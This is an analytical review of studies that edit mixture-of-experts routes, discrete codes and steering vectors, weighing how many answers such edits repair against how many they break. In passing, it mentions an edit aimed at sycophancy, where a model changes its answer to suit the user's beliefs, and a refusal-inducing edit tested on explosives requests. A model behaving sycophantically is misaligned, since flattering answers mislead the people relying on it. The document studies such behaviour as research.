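The routing head learns to choose codes without labeled examples. For each training text, it samples eight sequences of codes, and the method keeps the one that gives the text the highest probability. The method then trains the head to choose that sequence, and trains the code vectors and the language model to raise the text's probability further. Additional loss terms train the model to predict the text without codes and encourage varied use of the codebook. Choosing the best sequence requires the correct text, as in Expert Preference Optimization, but only during training.

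Across six small models and four question-answering benchmarks, accuracy was on average 6.6 percentage points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The comparison matched the number of updates but not the computation, since each update also had to score eight code sequences. Yu and colleagues then tested whether the codes mattered on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. The last two columns are calculated from the drops they report:

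| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Chosen codes | Random codes | No steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.0% | 55.3% | 50.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 56.4% | 64.1% | 58.4% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.4% | 72.3% | 64.2% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 80.6% | 68.9% | 63.2% |

In every model, replacing the codes with random ones did less harm than removing the vectors, causing 66–89% of the drop. The choice of codes therefore clearly matters, but some of the benefit comes from adding any of the learned vectors.

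Disabling a single code lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points on average, depending on the model, but sometimes raised it on particular topics. Without code 0, Qwen3-4B scored 9.8 points higher on chemistry. For example, it correctly classified a can of soda fizzing over as a physical change, which it had previously called chemical. Yu and colleagues suggest that code 0 leads the model to classify changes by how they look. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing which topic improved. The edit also applies everywhere the head had chosen code 0, so it doesn't identify one faulty choice.

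### Correcting sums by swapping a code

In a cleaner test, Yu and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on six-digit addition and subtraction, with one code per answer digit from a codebook of 30. It solved 95.5% of 2,600 test problems, compared with 73% for the same network trained without codes. Shuffling the codes among the digits of a problem cut accuracy to 26.6%, and using random codes cut it to 12.3%. Accuracy fell to 0.1% when every position had the same placeholder, though a placeholder may also disrupt the network because it is unfamiliar.

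Because this network depends on its codes, researchers tried to correct its mistakes by changing them. For each wrong answer, they tried 145 edits, replacing the code at each of five digit positions, one position at a time, with each of the other 29 codes. At three of the positions, at least one replacement corrected the answer in 27–31% of cases. At the other two, at least one replacement worked in 8% and 2% of cases.

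These are oracle results, because identifying which of the 29 replacements worked requires knowing the correct sum. Some corrections may be luck, since a digit has only ten possible values. Yu and colleagues report a rate of 93.5% for what they call a cross-operation transplant, but a random baseline reached 75.5%, so most of that result didn't depend on choosing the right code.

The best fixed rule replaced one particular code with another at one position. It corrected 10 wrong answers and made 5 right ones wrong, a net gain of around 0.2 percentage points on a set of 2,600 problems with about 117 errors. The rule came from a search over the same problems.

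Someone who knew each code's role might choose the replacement without trying all 29, although the repair experiment didn't use the roles this way. Many codes seem to have narrow roles. One occurred 93% of the time at digits where a carry could pass through a run of column sums equal to nine. However, the reported roles aren't fully consistent. Another code's most common role accounts for 84% of its uses in one part of the paper and 24% in another.

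### A choice of algorithm without a code

A network might also make a discrete choice without having a codebook or a router. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Grounding latent algorithm routing in transformer reasoning*, trained ordinary transformers on lists of 32 numerical examples, each followed by a new input whose output the model had to predict. The best statistical method depends on how the data arose:

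- Lasso regression suits data in which only a few input variables matter.
- Ridge regression suits data in which many of them matter.
- Huber regression resists outliers.
- Nearest-neighbour prediction suits patterns that differ from region to region.

Zhang and Ma define the model's route as the method whose prediction $A_k(e)$ is closest to the model's own prediction $f(e)$ for the list $e$:

$$\hat\rho(e) = \arg\min_k |f(e) - A_k(e)|$$

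Their theory treats the route as the method with the highest score. Let $\phi$ be a vector of statistics describing the examples, and let method $k$ have the score $s_k = a_k \cdot \phi$. Proposition 1 says when a linear probe can read the route from the hidden state. Suppose that $h = M\phi + \xi$, where $\xi$ is noise and the matrix $M$ has full column rank, meaning that it loses no information about $\phi$. The probe recovers the route $\rho$ exactly if

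$$\min_{j \neq \rho} (a_\rho - a_j) \cdot \phi > 2\,\|M^+\| \max_k \|a_k\|\, \|\xi\|$$

The pseudoinverse $M^+$ undoes $M$, so the probe can recover every score from $h$ with an error of at most $\|M^+\|\|a_k\|\|\xi\|$. The factor of 2 appears for the same reason that a router's choice is guaranteed to stay the same only if each score changes by less than half the margin.

Proposition 2 says when an edit can change the route. Write the scores as $g_k(h) = v_k \cdot h$. Adding a vector $\delta$ to $h$ changes the route to $r'$ if

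$$(v_{r'} - v_j) \cdot \delta > g_j(h) - g_{r'}(h) \quad \text{for every } j \neq r'$$

The edit must raise the new route's score relative to each rival's by more than the new route trails that rival. If the rest of the network is $L$-Lipschitz, meaning its output moves at most $L$ times as far as its input, the answer changes by at most $L\|\delta\|$.

For example, suppose two methods have $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0, 1)$, and the hidden state is $h = (1.0, 0.7)$. Method 1 scores 1.0 and method 2 scores 0.7. Adding $\delta = (-0.2, 0.2)$ to $h$ changes the scores to 0.8 and 0.9, so the route switches from method 1 to method 2. The edit has length 0.28, and the answer can move by at most $0.28L$.

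Both propositions assume that the route is a linear function of the hidden state, which is much of what a sceptic would dispute. They are useful as a guide to what to look for in an experiment.

### Edits that switch the method but keep the answer

In a model with 306 million parameters, a probe for the best method reached an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.51 when the labels were shuffled. Zhang and Ma then copied the part of the hidden state that carried this information from one list to another. They compared donors whose data suited the requested method with three kinds of control donor:

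| Donor | Switched to the requested method | Switched to another method | Answer quality retained | Rise in prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18.7% | 21.5% | 92.8% | 0.031 |
| Same route as receiver | 13.2% | 10.6% | 97.4% | 0.008 |
| Wrong route | 24.5% | 39.8% | 91.9% | 0.037 |
| Requested route | 73.8% | 9.7% | 96.7% | 0.012 |

The edit had a specific effect on the model, since donors with the wrong route mostly caused other switches and did more damage. Switches were more common in the quarter of cases where the model's answer matched one method most clearly (85.9%) than in the quarter where the match was least clear (51.2%). This suggests that the switches were not just tiny changes in the answer that changed its label because two methods nearly agreed.

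The small rise in error is harder to explain. On data where few variables matter, lasso has an error of 0.149 and ridge 0.375. Averaged over the six kinds of data in the benchmark, using the less suitable method of each pair would raise the error by about 0.13. If 74% of answers had really switched to an unsuitable method, the error should have risen by roughly 0.10, but it rose by only 0.012. Perhaps many answers moved only part of the way, or the two methods often gave similar answers for the particular input.

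The edit is meant to change the algorithm and leave the answer intact, whereas correcting a wrong algorithm should improve the answer. The average error rose slightly in this experiment, so it is evidence that edits can control which algorithm the model uses, but not that they can correct its errors. Zhang and Ma also limit their claims to models trained on this benchmark.

They also trained MoE versions. In the larger version that selects a single expert, the expert's index is only a rough label for the method, since 76.9% of the choices matched the method most often associated with the selected expert.

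### Experts that write in one direction

An expert's index would be a better label if the expert did only one thing. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, use experts so small that each has a single input direction $d_i$ and a single output direction $u_i$:

$$E_i(x) = u_i \,\text{SiLU}(d_i \cdot x)$$

SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function of one number. Expert $i$ can only add a multiple of $u_i$ for any token, so selecting it is much like selecting a code of variable strength. Multiplying $u_i$ by the unembedding matrix gives the words that the expert makes more likely. When inspected by hand, about 15% of the 8,192 experts had one clear theme, such as European capitals, and another 65% were moderately mixed.

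The router also gives each expert a position, called its centroid, in a 64-dimensional space. It places the token in the same space and selects the experts whose centroids are closest to it in direction. To steer the model, Ternovtsii and Bilak add an expert's centroid to the token's position. Steering towards a time expert raised the probability of time words by a median of 321% over 44 prompts, and steering towards a geography expert raised the probability of geography words by a median of 56% over 39 prompts. For eight other categories, the increases ranged from 3% for social words to 84% for small integers.

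Blocking a single expert lowered the probability of time words by 33.7% and of place words by 23.2%, while blocking a random expert had no effect. The random expert is a weak control because these models select at most about 12 of the 1,024 experts in a layer for each token, and a random one was almost certainly not among them. Blocking another selected expert would have been a fairer comparison. In a separate test, rewriting the geography expert's output direction nearly halved the probability of place words on relevant prompts and had no effect on control prompts, but this method changes the model's weights.

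Two edits at the same layer interfered with each other. Steering towards time alone raised time words by 567%, but the increase fell to 41% when it was combined with steering towards geography at the same layer. The increase was 513% when it was combined with an edit for numbers at a different layer. A repair that needs several experts might therefore have to spread them over different layers.

An ordinary linear router also allows control. In a comparable model that used one, a logit bias raised the probability of place words by 293%. The advantage of the geometric router is that an experimenter can find an expert from its position without first running test prompts. All these models have only 76–84 million parameters, and Ternovtsii and Bilak don't claim that the results extend to large ones.

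### Experts with their own coordinates

The experts in a standard MoE layer all write to the same coordinates of the hidden state, so their contributions mix. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, let every expert read the full hidden state but write only to its own coordinates. If $S_e$ is the set belonging to expert $e$, $g_e$ its gate weight and $u_e(x)$ its output, then

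$$y_{S_e} = \begin{cases} g_e\, u_e(x) & \text{if the router selects } e \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The main model has 19 layers, each with 768 experts and one coordinate per expert. The router selects 38 experts for each token. An AI model described coordinates based on the passages in which they were most active, then scored the descriptions on new passages. The average score was 0.523, compared with 0.268 for a standard MoE, on a scale where 0 means a description fits no better than another coordinate's. The standard model predicted text better, with a loss of 2.22 nats against 2.417, though it used 3.3% more computation per token and about a third more parameters.

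The model completes "A right angle is 90" with "degrees" at a probability of 0.715. Setting four related coordinates to zero lowered the logit for "degrees" by 1.79, while 95% of 1,000 matched random sets lowered it by less than 0.15. But the probability fell only to 0.670, a drop of about 0.21 in log-odds, so the logits of competing words must have fallen by nearly as much as the logit for "degrees".

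Adding values to coordinates had a larger effect. Mankash and colleagues took the seven largest positive values from the right-angle prompt, multiplied them by 1.5, and added them while the model processed "A rectangle has four". The model's top prediction changed from "sides" to "degrees". None of 500 random sets with the same layers and values produced this change. They chose the example and strength during their experiments, and the edit turned a right answer into a wrong one, but the comparison with random sets still shows that it matters which coordinates are edited.

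They also built a seven-coordinate edit from one example of a refusal. Applied to 100 requests about building explosives, it changed the next word after "I am" to the start of a refusal in all 100 cases, compared with an average of 6.8 for matched random edits. A similar edit had no effect in a dense model, but the two edits had very different strengths, 1.5 in the new architecture and 0.10 in the dense model. Each was the weakest setting among those that worked equally well on validation requests. When a detector decided which requests to edit, 99 of the 100 hazardous requests led to a refusal word, but so did 9 of 100 harmless ones, up from 1 before the edit.

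These interventions change the numbers that experts write, but not the route. They can do this even at coordinates whose experts the router did not select. They are evidence that separating the experts' outputs makes those outputs easier to control, but they don't show that selecting different experts would have the same effect.

### Codes with no effect on the answer

A code can also be readable and still have almost no influence. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, built Discrete Latent Reasoning, a system that replaces written reasoning with a shorter sequence of codes. It is unrelated to Dynamic Latent Routing. To create the codes, they turn worked solutions into images of text, compress the images into vectors and replace each vector with its nearest codebook entry. They train a decoder to recover the written solution from the codes, so that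 people can read the codes. The language model then learns to output the codes after each question, followed by the answer.

Chang and colleagues describe the codes as a "controllable and interpretable basis" for reasoning. Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CALR*, tested the control. They kept the question fixed, changed the codes and measured the share of correct answers. They ran the same tests on Render-of-Thought, a system whose intermediate states are continuous:

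| Intermediate states | Discrete Latent Reasoning | Render-of-Thought |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Taken from another problem | about 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Same states for every problem | about 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Random | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Deleted | 0.51 | 0.01 |

Hiding the question from the discrete system at the answering stage while keeping its codes reduced accuracy to 0.01. The codes contained recoverable reasoning, but the model answered almost entirely from the question. Correcting a mistaken step in the codes would therefore probably not have changed the answer.

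Render-of-Thought is just as accurate when its intermediate states are replaced with states from an unrelated problem. Its accuracy collapses when the states are deleted, so a deletion test alone would have misleadingly suggested that the model relies on the reasoning in them. Accuracy instead depends on having states of a familiar kind, whichever problem they come from.

Wei and colleagues trace both failures to training. Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the intermediate states and $y$ the answer. The answer loss is $-\log p(y \mid x, z)$, and a model can reduce it using the question alone, with

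$$p(y \mid x, z) = p(y \mid x, z') \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

A separate loss makes the codes readable, but neither loss requires the answer to depend on their contents. In Tamkin and colleagues' networks, by contrast, an attention head's output can reach the residual stream only through its lookup. Dynamic Latent Routing adds its vectors directly to the hidden states and, during training, selects codes for their effect on the text's probability.

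The tested version of Discrete Latent Reasoning had received only supervised training. Chang and colleagues follow this with reinforcement learning, which also rewards codes whose decoded text leads a second model to the right answer. This may improve the reasoning in the codes, but it still doesn't require the first model to use them.

To stop the model from bypassing its intermediate states, Wei and colleagues train those states with a separate reader that must produce the answer without seeing the question. A model trained this way solved 63.8% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 37.8% for Render-of-Thought with the same number of intermediate states. However, its states are continuous, so there is no finite list of replacements to try.

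## Repairs, damage and transfer to other tasks

An edit that changes the answer can still do more harm than good. Its value depends on whether it repairs other errors of the same kind, whether it helps on other tasks, and whether it breaks answers that were right. Comparing accuracy before and after the edit doesn't show how many answers it repaired and how many it broke, because the two cancel out. An edit that repairs ten answers and breaks nine gets the same score as one that repairs one and breaks none.

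### Repair rate, damage rate and net effect

Suppose an experimenter runs the same inputs with and without the edit. The repair rate $r$ is the share of wrong outputs that the edit makes right, and the damage rate $d$ is the share of right outputs that it makes wrong. If a share $e$ of the unedited outputs is wrong, the edit changes accuracy by

$$\text{net effect} = e\,r - (1-e)\,d$$

Applied to every input, the edit therefore raises accuracy only if

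$$e > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

The right-hand side is the break-even error rate. Right answers usually outnumber wrong ones, so an edit can break more answers than it repairs even when its repair rate is much higher than its damage rate.

The repair and damage rates are both known for two of the edits described earlier. R2-T2, which adjusts expert weights separately for each question, repaired 28.1% of one model's wrong answers on a spatial benchmark and broke 2.3% of its right ones, so its break-even error rate is 7.6%. The best fixed code swap in the small addition network repaired 8.5% of wrong sums and broke 0.2% of right ones. Its break-even rate is 2.3% and the network's error rate was 4.5%, so the swap repaired more sums than it broke.

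Random edits also repair some errors, as the earlier controls showed. If the new answer doesn't depend on the old one, $r$ and $d$ sum to 1. For example, an edited model that is right 30% of the time, whether or not it was right before, "repairs" 30% of the errors ($r = 0.3$) and breaks 70% of the right answers ($d = 0.7$).

### Four ways to recover missed hazards

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) counted repairs and damage on a medical task. They gave two models 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which contained a hazard that required action, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Physicians supplied the correct labels. Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model, detected 65 of the hazards. Steerling-8B, whose computation passes through a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts, detected 51.

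Neither is an MoE model, and none of the four correction methods changes a route or replaces a codebook entry. Two of the methods do act on concept-level variables, which are the closest relatives of codes here:

- Concept steering sets 20 of Steerling's concepts to a chosen value between 0 and 1 at every token.
- Feature steering uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of learned features. It fixes the values of 20 hazard-related features in Qwen's layer 14.

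The other two methods, activation patching and truthfulness separator vector steering, are nearly the same. Both add a continuous vector to Qwen's hidden state at the last token, at layer 22 or layer 23. Each vector points from the average state on missed hazards to the average state on detected ones.

| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
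| Random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Hazard features fixed | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Random features fixed | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Layer-22 vector, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
| Layer-22 vector, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
| Layer-23 vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Random vector, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| Random vector, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |
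| Layer-23 vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |

(The rows for concepts cover only the cases that physicians wrote for the study.)

### Concept edits did no better than random ones

The best fixed setting for concept steering switched the hazard concepts off, although the goal was to make the model notice hazards. Its effect was statistically indistinguishable from that of switching off random concepts. After the random edit, Steerling detected 31% of the hazards it had previously missed and 38% of those it had previously detected, so its new answers barely depended on its old ones.

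Many of the changed judgments may not be due to the concepts themselves. The 20 hazard concepts had an average activation of only about 0.05, so setting them to 0 was a small change, yet it altered 42 of 132 judgments. Basu and colleagues generated the baseline answers with random sampling, and if they sampled the edited answers too, even a tiny disturbance could have led to different text. Repeating the unedited runs with different random seeds would have shown how often the judgments change without an edit.

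Feature steering changed no judgments, although 3,695 features were significantly associated with hazards. Basu and colleagues suggest that information bypassed the edited layer through the residual stream. However, they describe the method as rebuilding the residual stream itself from the edited features, which should leave no bypass at the tokens it covers. The edit may have been too weak or may not have taken effect. Checking whether it changed any next-token probabilities would help determine which.

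### Nineteen repairs and four losses

The last row of the table is the study's best-known result. It comes from continuous steering, so it can be compared with routing edits but is not evidence about them. The repair rate was 24% (95% interval 16% to 35%) and the damage rate was 6% (2% to 15%).

The direction of the vector probably matters at high strength. At strength 5, the layer-23 vector had a net gain of 10, while a random vector had a net loss of 6. There was no random comparison at strength 10. At strength 1, the real and random vectors both changed five to seven answers each way. Some of those changes may come from random sampling, which was used for the baseline answers but not the steered ones.

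It is less clear that the vector would repair other missed hazards, because Basu and colleagues tested it on the same 79 missed and 65 detected cases they used to compute it.

Some of the repairs may also be only changes in wording. The scoring program looked for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed equivalents such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". Refining the phrase list cut the number of hazards Qwen was scored as missing from 79 to 39, before any steering. Basu and colleagues argue that these scoring errors don't bias the comparison, because the same program scored edited and unedited answers. But an edit that only made the model use the listed phrases would still count as a repair.

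The study's biggest gap is that it gives no steering results for the 256 harmless cases. An edit that made the model raise the alarm at every message would correct all 79 missed hazards and keep all 65 detections. The vector points towards states in which the model raised the alarm, so steering could plausibly cause more false alarms. Qwen judged 216 harmless cases correctly before steering, and new false alarms on 15 of them (7%) would cancel the net gain.

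### Applying the edit to every case

Suppose, generously, that the damage rate of 6% holds for all right answers. The break-even error rate is then

$$\frac{4/65}{19/79 + 4/65} \approx 20\%$$

Qwen had missed 55% of the hazards, so the edit could repair more answers than it broke. A model that makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases has an error rate far below the threshold. The edit would repair about 12 answers and break about 58, lowering accuracy from 95% to about 90%. Taking the two rates at opposite ends of their intervals puts the threshold as low as 6.5% or as high as 48%.

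The threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. If a breakage mattered only a tenth as much as an original error, the threshold would fall to 2.5%, and the edit would be worth using on those 1,000 cases. That weighting might suit false alarms, but the four breakages the study counted were missed hazards.

An alternative is to edit only the cases that a detector flags, so that the break-even rate applies to those cases alone. Suppose a detector flags 80% of the 50 errors and 10% of the 950 right answers. Errors then make up 40 of the 135 flagged cases, or 30%, and the edit repairs about 10 answers and breaks about 6. This assumes that flagged answers are as easy to repair or break as others, which may well be false, since a detector tends to flag borderline cases. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) builds a condition of this kind into its edit for MoE models. The edit targets sycophancy, where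 a model changes its answer to suit the user's beliefs, and is meant to act only when that behaviour is present.

### Using English mathematics experts in other languages

Bandarkar and colleagues ran the most systematic test of transfer between languages in MoE models. They found that models do better in a language when their middle layers route its text much as they route English. In OLMoE, the correlation between a language's routing difference from English and the model's reading accuracy in that language ranged from −0.80 to −0.95 across the middle layers. In GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation was weaker, at −0.40 to −0.60.

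A correlation like this could mean only that a model routes well in the languages it handles well, so Bandarkar and colleagues tried changing the routes. They scored each expert by the share of tokens for which the router selects it in English mathematics problems, minus the same share in general English text. An expert selected for 45% of mathematics tokens and 10% of general-text tokens scores 0.35. They then took the middle-layer experts that scored above a threshold and raised their router logits at every token of mathematics questions in other languages. They used the same procedure for medicine.

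The mathematics test, MGSM, has 250 school-level word problems in each of ten languages besides English. The medical test has 420 multiple-choice questions in each of 14 languages.

| Test | Model | Experts raised | Average, other languages | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22 | 76.4% → 78.0% | 95.2% → 94.8% |
| Mathematics | Phi-3.5-MoE | 12 | 57.5% → 58.9% | 88.0% → 85.6% |
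| Mathematics | GPT-OSS-20B | 9 | 68.9% → 71.5% | 89.6% → 89.2% |
| Medicine | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 23 | 68.2% → 69.1% | 82.4% → 83.1% |
| Medicine | Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 | 57.8% → 58.8% | 75.5% → 75.5% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-20B | 6 | 63.8% → 64.5% | 79.0% → 78.1% |

Accuracy rose in 54 of the 72 combinations of model, test and non-English language, and fell in 12. The changes ranged from a gain of 9.6 points for GPT-OSS-20B on Swahili mathematics to a loss of 4.4 for Qwen3 on Thai mathematics. The average changes are statistically significant across languages. But each test uses translations of the same questions, so ten languages provide less independent evidence than ten separate tests would.

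The study reports accuracy but not how many answers the edits repaired or broke. Qwen3 gained 38 correct answers out of 2,500 in mathematics, which could mean 38 repairs and no breakages, or 100 repairs and 62 breakages. The slight fall in English suggests some damage. A repair rate of 9% and a damage rate of 0.9% would produce both the gain and the fall, because Qwen3 makes far fewer mistakes in English and so has fewer to repair. These rates are only illustrative, because the English score fell by a single question.

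### Misplaced edits hurt, by an unknown amount

Bandarkar and colleagues report that random or slightly misplaced edits lowered accuracy, but they give no figures. Raising the logits of experts just outside the chosen layers turned the gain into a loss. Switching experts off never helped, whether they were the mathematics experts or those the router selects more often for non-English text. These failures make it less likely that an arbitrary disturbance would have raised the scores, though a matched control would raise the logits of the same number of randomly chosen experts in the same layers.

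They also tuned the threshold and the size of the increase for each model and test, apparently on the same questions used for the final scores. The gains are one or two points, so choosing the best of several settings could account for part of them.

The evidence therefore supports only a specific kind of transfer, in which raising experts chosen with English data helped a little with the same subject in other languages. The study doesn't report how raising the mathematics experts affects medical questions or ordinary conversation. It found that no expert was strongly specialised both for a subject and for non-English text, which is encouraging but doesn't measure damage. Raising the experts for particular facts did not help across languages.

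### Keeping answers faithful to a document

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, tested an edit for a different kind of error. When a model receives a document with a question, it sometimes answers from what it learned in training, and their method, SteerMoE, aims to make it rely on the document instead.

To choose the experts, they ran questions from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, both with and without the passage. As in the multilingual study, they scored each expert by a difference in selection rates, in this case its rate on the question's tokens with the passage minus its rate without it.

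They switched off the experts with the most negative scores, and in some models also forced on those with the most positive ones. The numbers varied widely. They switched off 500 of 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B and forced on none, while in Mixtral-8x7B they switched off 100 of 256 and forced on ten.

They then applied each model's edit to five other faithfulness tests. In one, the documents contradict each other, and the model should point this out. In another, the document doesn't contain the answer, and the model should reply "unanswerable". The other three contain deliberately false facts that the model should repeat. MCTest, a reading test with no such trap, served as a check for damage. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after the edit:

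| Model | Contradictory documents | No answer in document | False facts (FaithEval) | False facts (CF-TriviaQA) | False facts (MQuAKE) | MCTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28 → 45 | 47 → 59 | 52 → 57 | 81 → 85 | 81 → 97 | 95 → 95 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 74 → 88 | 37 → 43 | 35 → 42 | 52 → 64 | 83 → 97 | 95 → 98 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78 → 80 | 28 → 24 | 42 → 51 | 64 → 72 | 75 → 91 | 96 → 92 |
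| Phi-3.5-MoE | 21 → 19 | 29 → 39 | 56 → 64 | 78 → 82 | 39 → 60 | 98 → 95 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 52 → 55 | 49 → 28 | 64 → 68 | 71 → 79 | 47 → 74 | 95 → 88 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 40 → 45 | 26 → 38 | 68 → 70 | 82 → 82 | 97 → 94 | 84 → 83 |

Faithfulness improved in 25 of 30 comparisons, even though the experts came from a different dataset. This is the best evidence from the routing edits considered here that a fixed edit can repair further errors of the same kind.

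The same edit can also do serious damage. Mixtral has both the largest gain in the table, 27 points on MQuAKE, and the largest loss, 21 points when the document contains no answer. Perhaps the edit made Mixtral answer from the document even when it contained no answer. Its accuracy on MCTest fell from 95% to 88%, so its errors more than doubled. Fayyaz and colleagues describe the effect on this test as minimal, which is fair for Qwen3 but not for Mixtral.

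MCTest is also a lenient check, because its questions are about a text that the model is given, and answering them is close to the skill that the edit is meant to strengthen. The edit switches off experts that are more active without a document, so it is most likely to harm the model's ability to answer questions from memory. The faithfulness experiments include no such questions.

Whether a change counts as a repair or as damage here also depends on whether the user wants an answer that is faithful to the document or one that is true. If the document states that Google developed the iPod, the faithful answer is Google, which is false.

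### Controls for the faithfulness edit

Fayyaz and colleagues compared their chosen experts with random ones only for another behaviour. For faithfulness, the closest they came to a control was comparing two ways to rank experts in Qwen3. Switching off 500 experts chosen by their own score raised accuracy on MQuAKE from 81% to 97%, while switching off 500 chosen by the log-odds ratio, another common statistic, raised it only to 82%. So the choice of experts matters, but the comparison may overstate the advantage of their score, because the log-odds ratio can be large for experts that the router rarely selects, and switching those off changes little. Random experts with matching selection rates would be a fairer control.

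The two studies also differ on whether to switch experts on or off. Fayyaz and colleagues prefer switching them off, because the router can then choose among the remaining experts. In Qwen3, the text became less fluent after far fewer experts were forced on than switched off. Bandarkar and colleagues got improvements only by increasing the use of experts. But the studies had different goals. Switching experts off suits suppressing a tendency to answer from memory, while bringing mathematical skills into another language may require particular experts to run.

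### One position or all of them

Both edits act on every token. Editing a single position would probably do less damage, but it might not change the model's behaviour. By contrast, *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) studies continuous activations in Llama-3.2-3B, a model without experts.

Each prompt contained five worked examples of a simple task, such as writing a word in capitals, followed by a new input. The researchers averaged the hidden states from prompts for one task, inserted the averages into a prompt for another, and counted how often the model performed the first task instead of the second.

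Replacing the hidden state at one position never transferred the task. At the last token of the examples, transfer was 0% at all 28 layers, even though a probe could identify the task there with 100% accuracy from layer 4 onwards. Transfer was also 0% at the first token of the new input. Replacing every token of the examples at layer 8 produced up to 96% transfer (from capitals to repeating a word). Replacing only the examples' outputs produced 94%, and replacing only their inputs produced none.

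Nearly all the output positions were necessary. When Cheng and Zhang replaced the activations at ten of about 19 positions, chosen at random, transfer averaged 10% over three pairs of tasks, compared with 90% when they replaced all of them. Inserting activations from random sources or noise of equal size had no effect. Shuffling the inserted activations among positions still gave 55% transfer for the capitals-to-repetition pair, so they didn't all have to be in the right position.

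Transfer reached 50% in only seven of 56 ordered pairs of tasks, all among four mechanical tasks: writing in capitals, repeating a word, counting letters and doubling a number. One of these seven looks too easy, because when the model receives a number to double, writing it "in capitals" leaves it unchanged. A model that merely stopped doubling would therefore count as a complete success.

The failure of single-position edits is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. Cheng and Zhang tried three positions, none of which was the last token of the prompt, from which the model starts its answer. Their result also doesn't rule out local repairs, since Yoon and colleagues raised one token's probability by changing its route. Cheng and Zhang's result suggests that when a model infers something from many tokens, such as which task to perform, changing one of them is unlikely to override the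 rest. Even the successful transfers controlled the model rather than repaired it, because they made it perform a task that the prompt did not ask for.

### One input, every input or a new router

An experimenter can choose an edit for one input, apply a fixed edit to all inputs, or retrain the router. If the edits are changes to the router logits, the difference is easy to write down. Let $\delta_q$ be a change chosen for input $q$, $b$ a fixed change, and $\Delta W$ a change to the router's weights:

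$$s' = W_r x + \delta_q, \qquad s' = W_r x + b, \qquad s' = (W_r + \Delta W)\,x$$

The fixed change pushes every token towards the same experts, including tokens the model already handled correctly. A retrained router can push different tokens towards different experts, because $\Delta W x$ depends on the hidden state. In principle, it could therefore repair errors without changing correct answers, if the hidden states differ enough. However, the retrained router affects every text the model processes from then on.

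| Approach | Main evidence | Damage measure usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Edit for one input | Searches that use the correct answer; test-time rerouting | Right answers broken when the method doesn't know which answers are wrong |
| Fixed edit for all inputs | Multilingual routing; SteerMoE | Separate counts of repairs and breakages; tasks unlike the target |
| Retrained router | Expert Preference Optimization; ordinary router tuning | Subjects outside the training data |

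For a single input, a search that uses the correct answer can't do damage, because the experimenter can keep the original route whenever no alternative is better. A usable method has to work without the correct answer, so it can make a correct output wrong. The gains from test-time rerouting described earlier are mostly changes in accuracy, so they don't show the damage rate either. Transfer is less of a concern for test-time rerouting, because it computes a new edit for each input and then discards it.

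A fixed edit needs the widest range of checks. *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (2026) reports that training-free steering towards domain experts beat supervised fine-tuning. However, higher accuracy in the chosen domain doesn't rule out losses elsewhere. These losses may also appear in unexpected places. When Athmaram and colleagues steered towards nature, words about religion also became more likely.

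Yoon and colleagues retrained a router on one set of competition mathematics problems and tested it on two others, which is near transfer and gives little evidence about other subjects. Some researchers instead use routing patterns to choose which experts to train. *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (2026) freezes the router and updates only experts selected by language. Bai, Tong and colleagues, in *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, look for experts that help a model use a document, as possible targets for training. Such updates also change the model for every input that reaches those experts, so their repairs, damage and transfer need to be measured too.

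Much of that accounting would require no extra experiments, because a researcher who has run the edited and unedited models on the same questions can already count the answers that stayed right, stayed wrong, improved or got worse. Anyone could then use those four numbers to calculate the break-even error rate and compare it with their own model's error rate.
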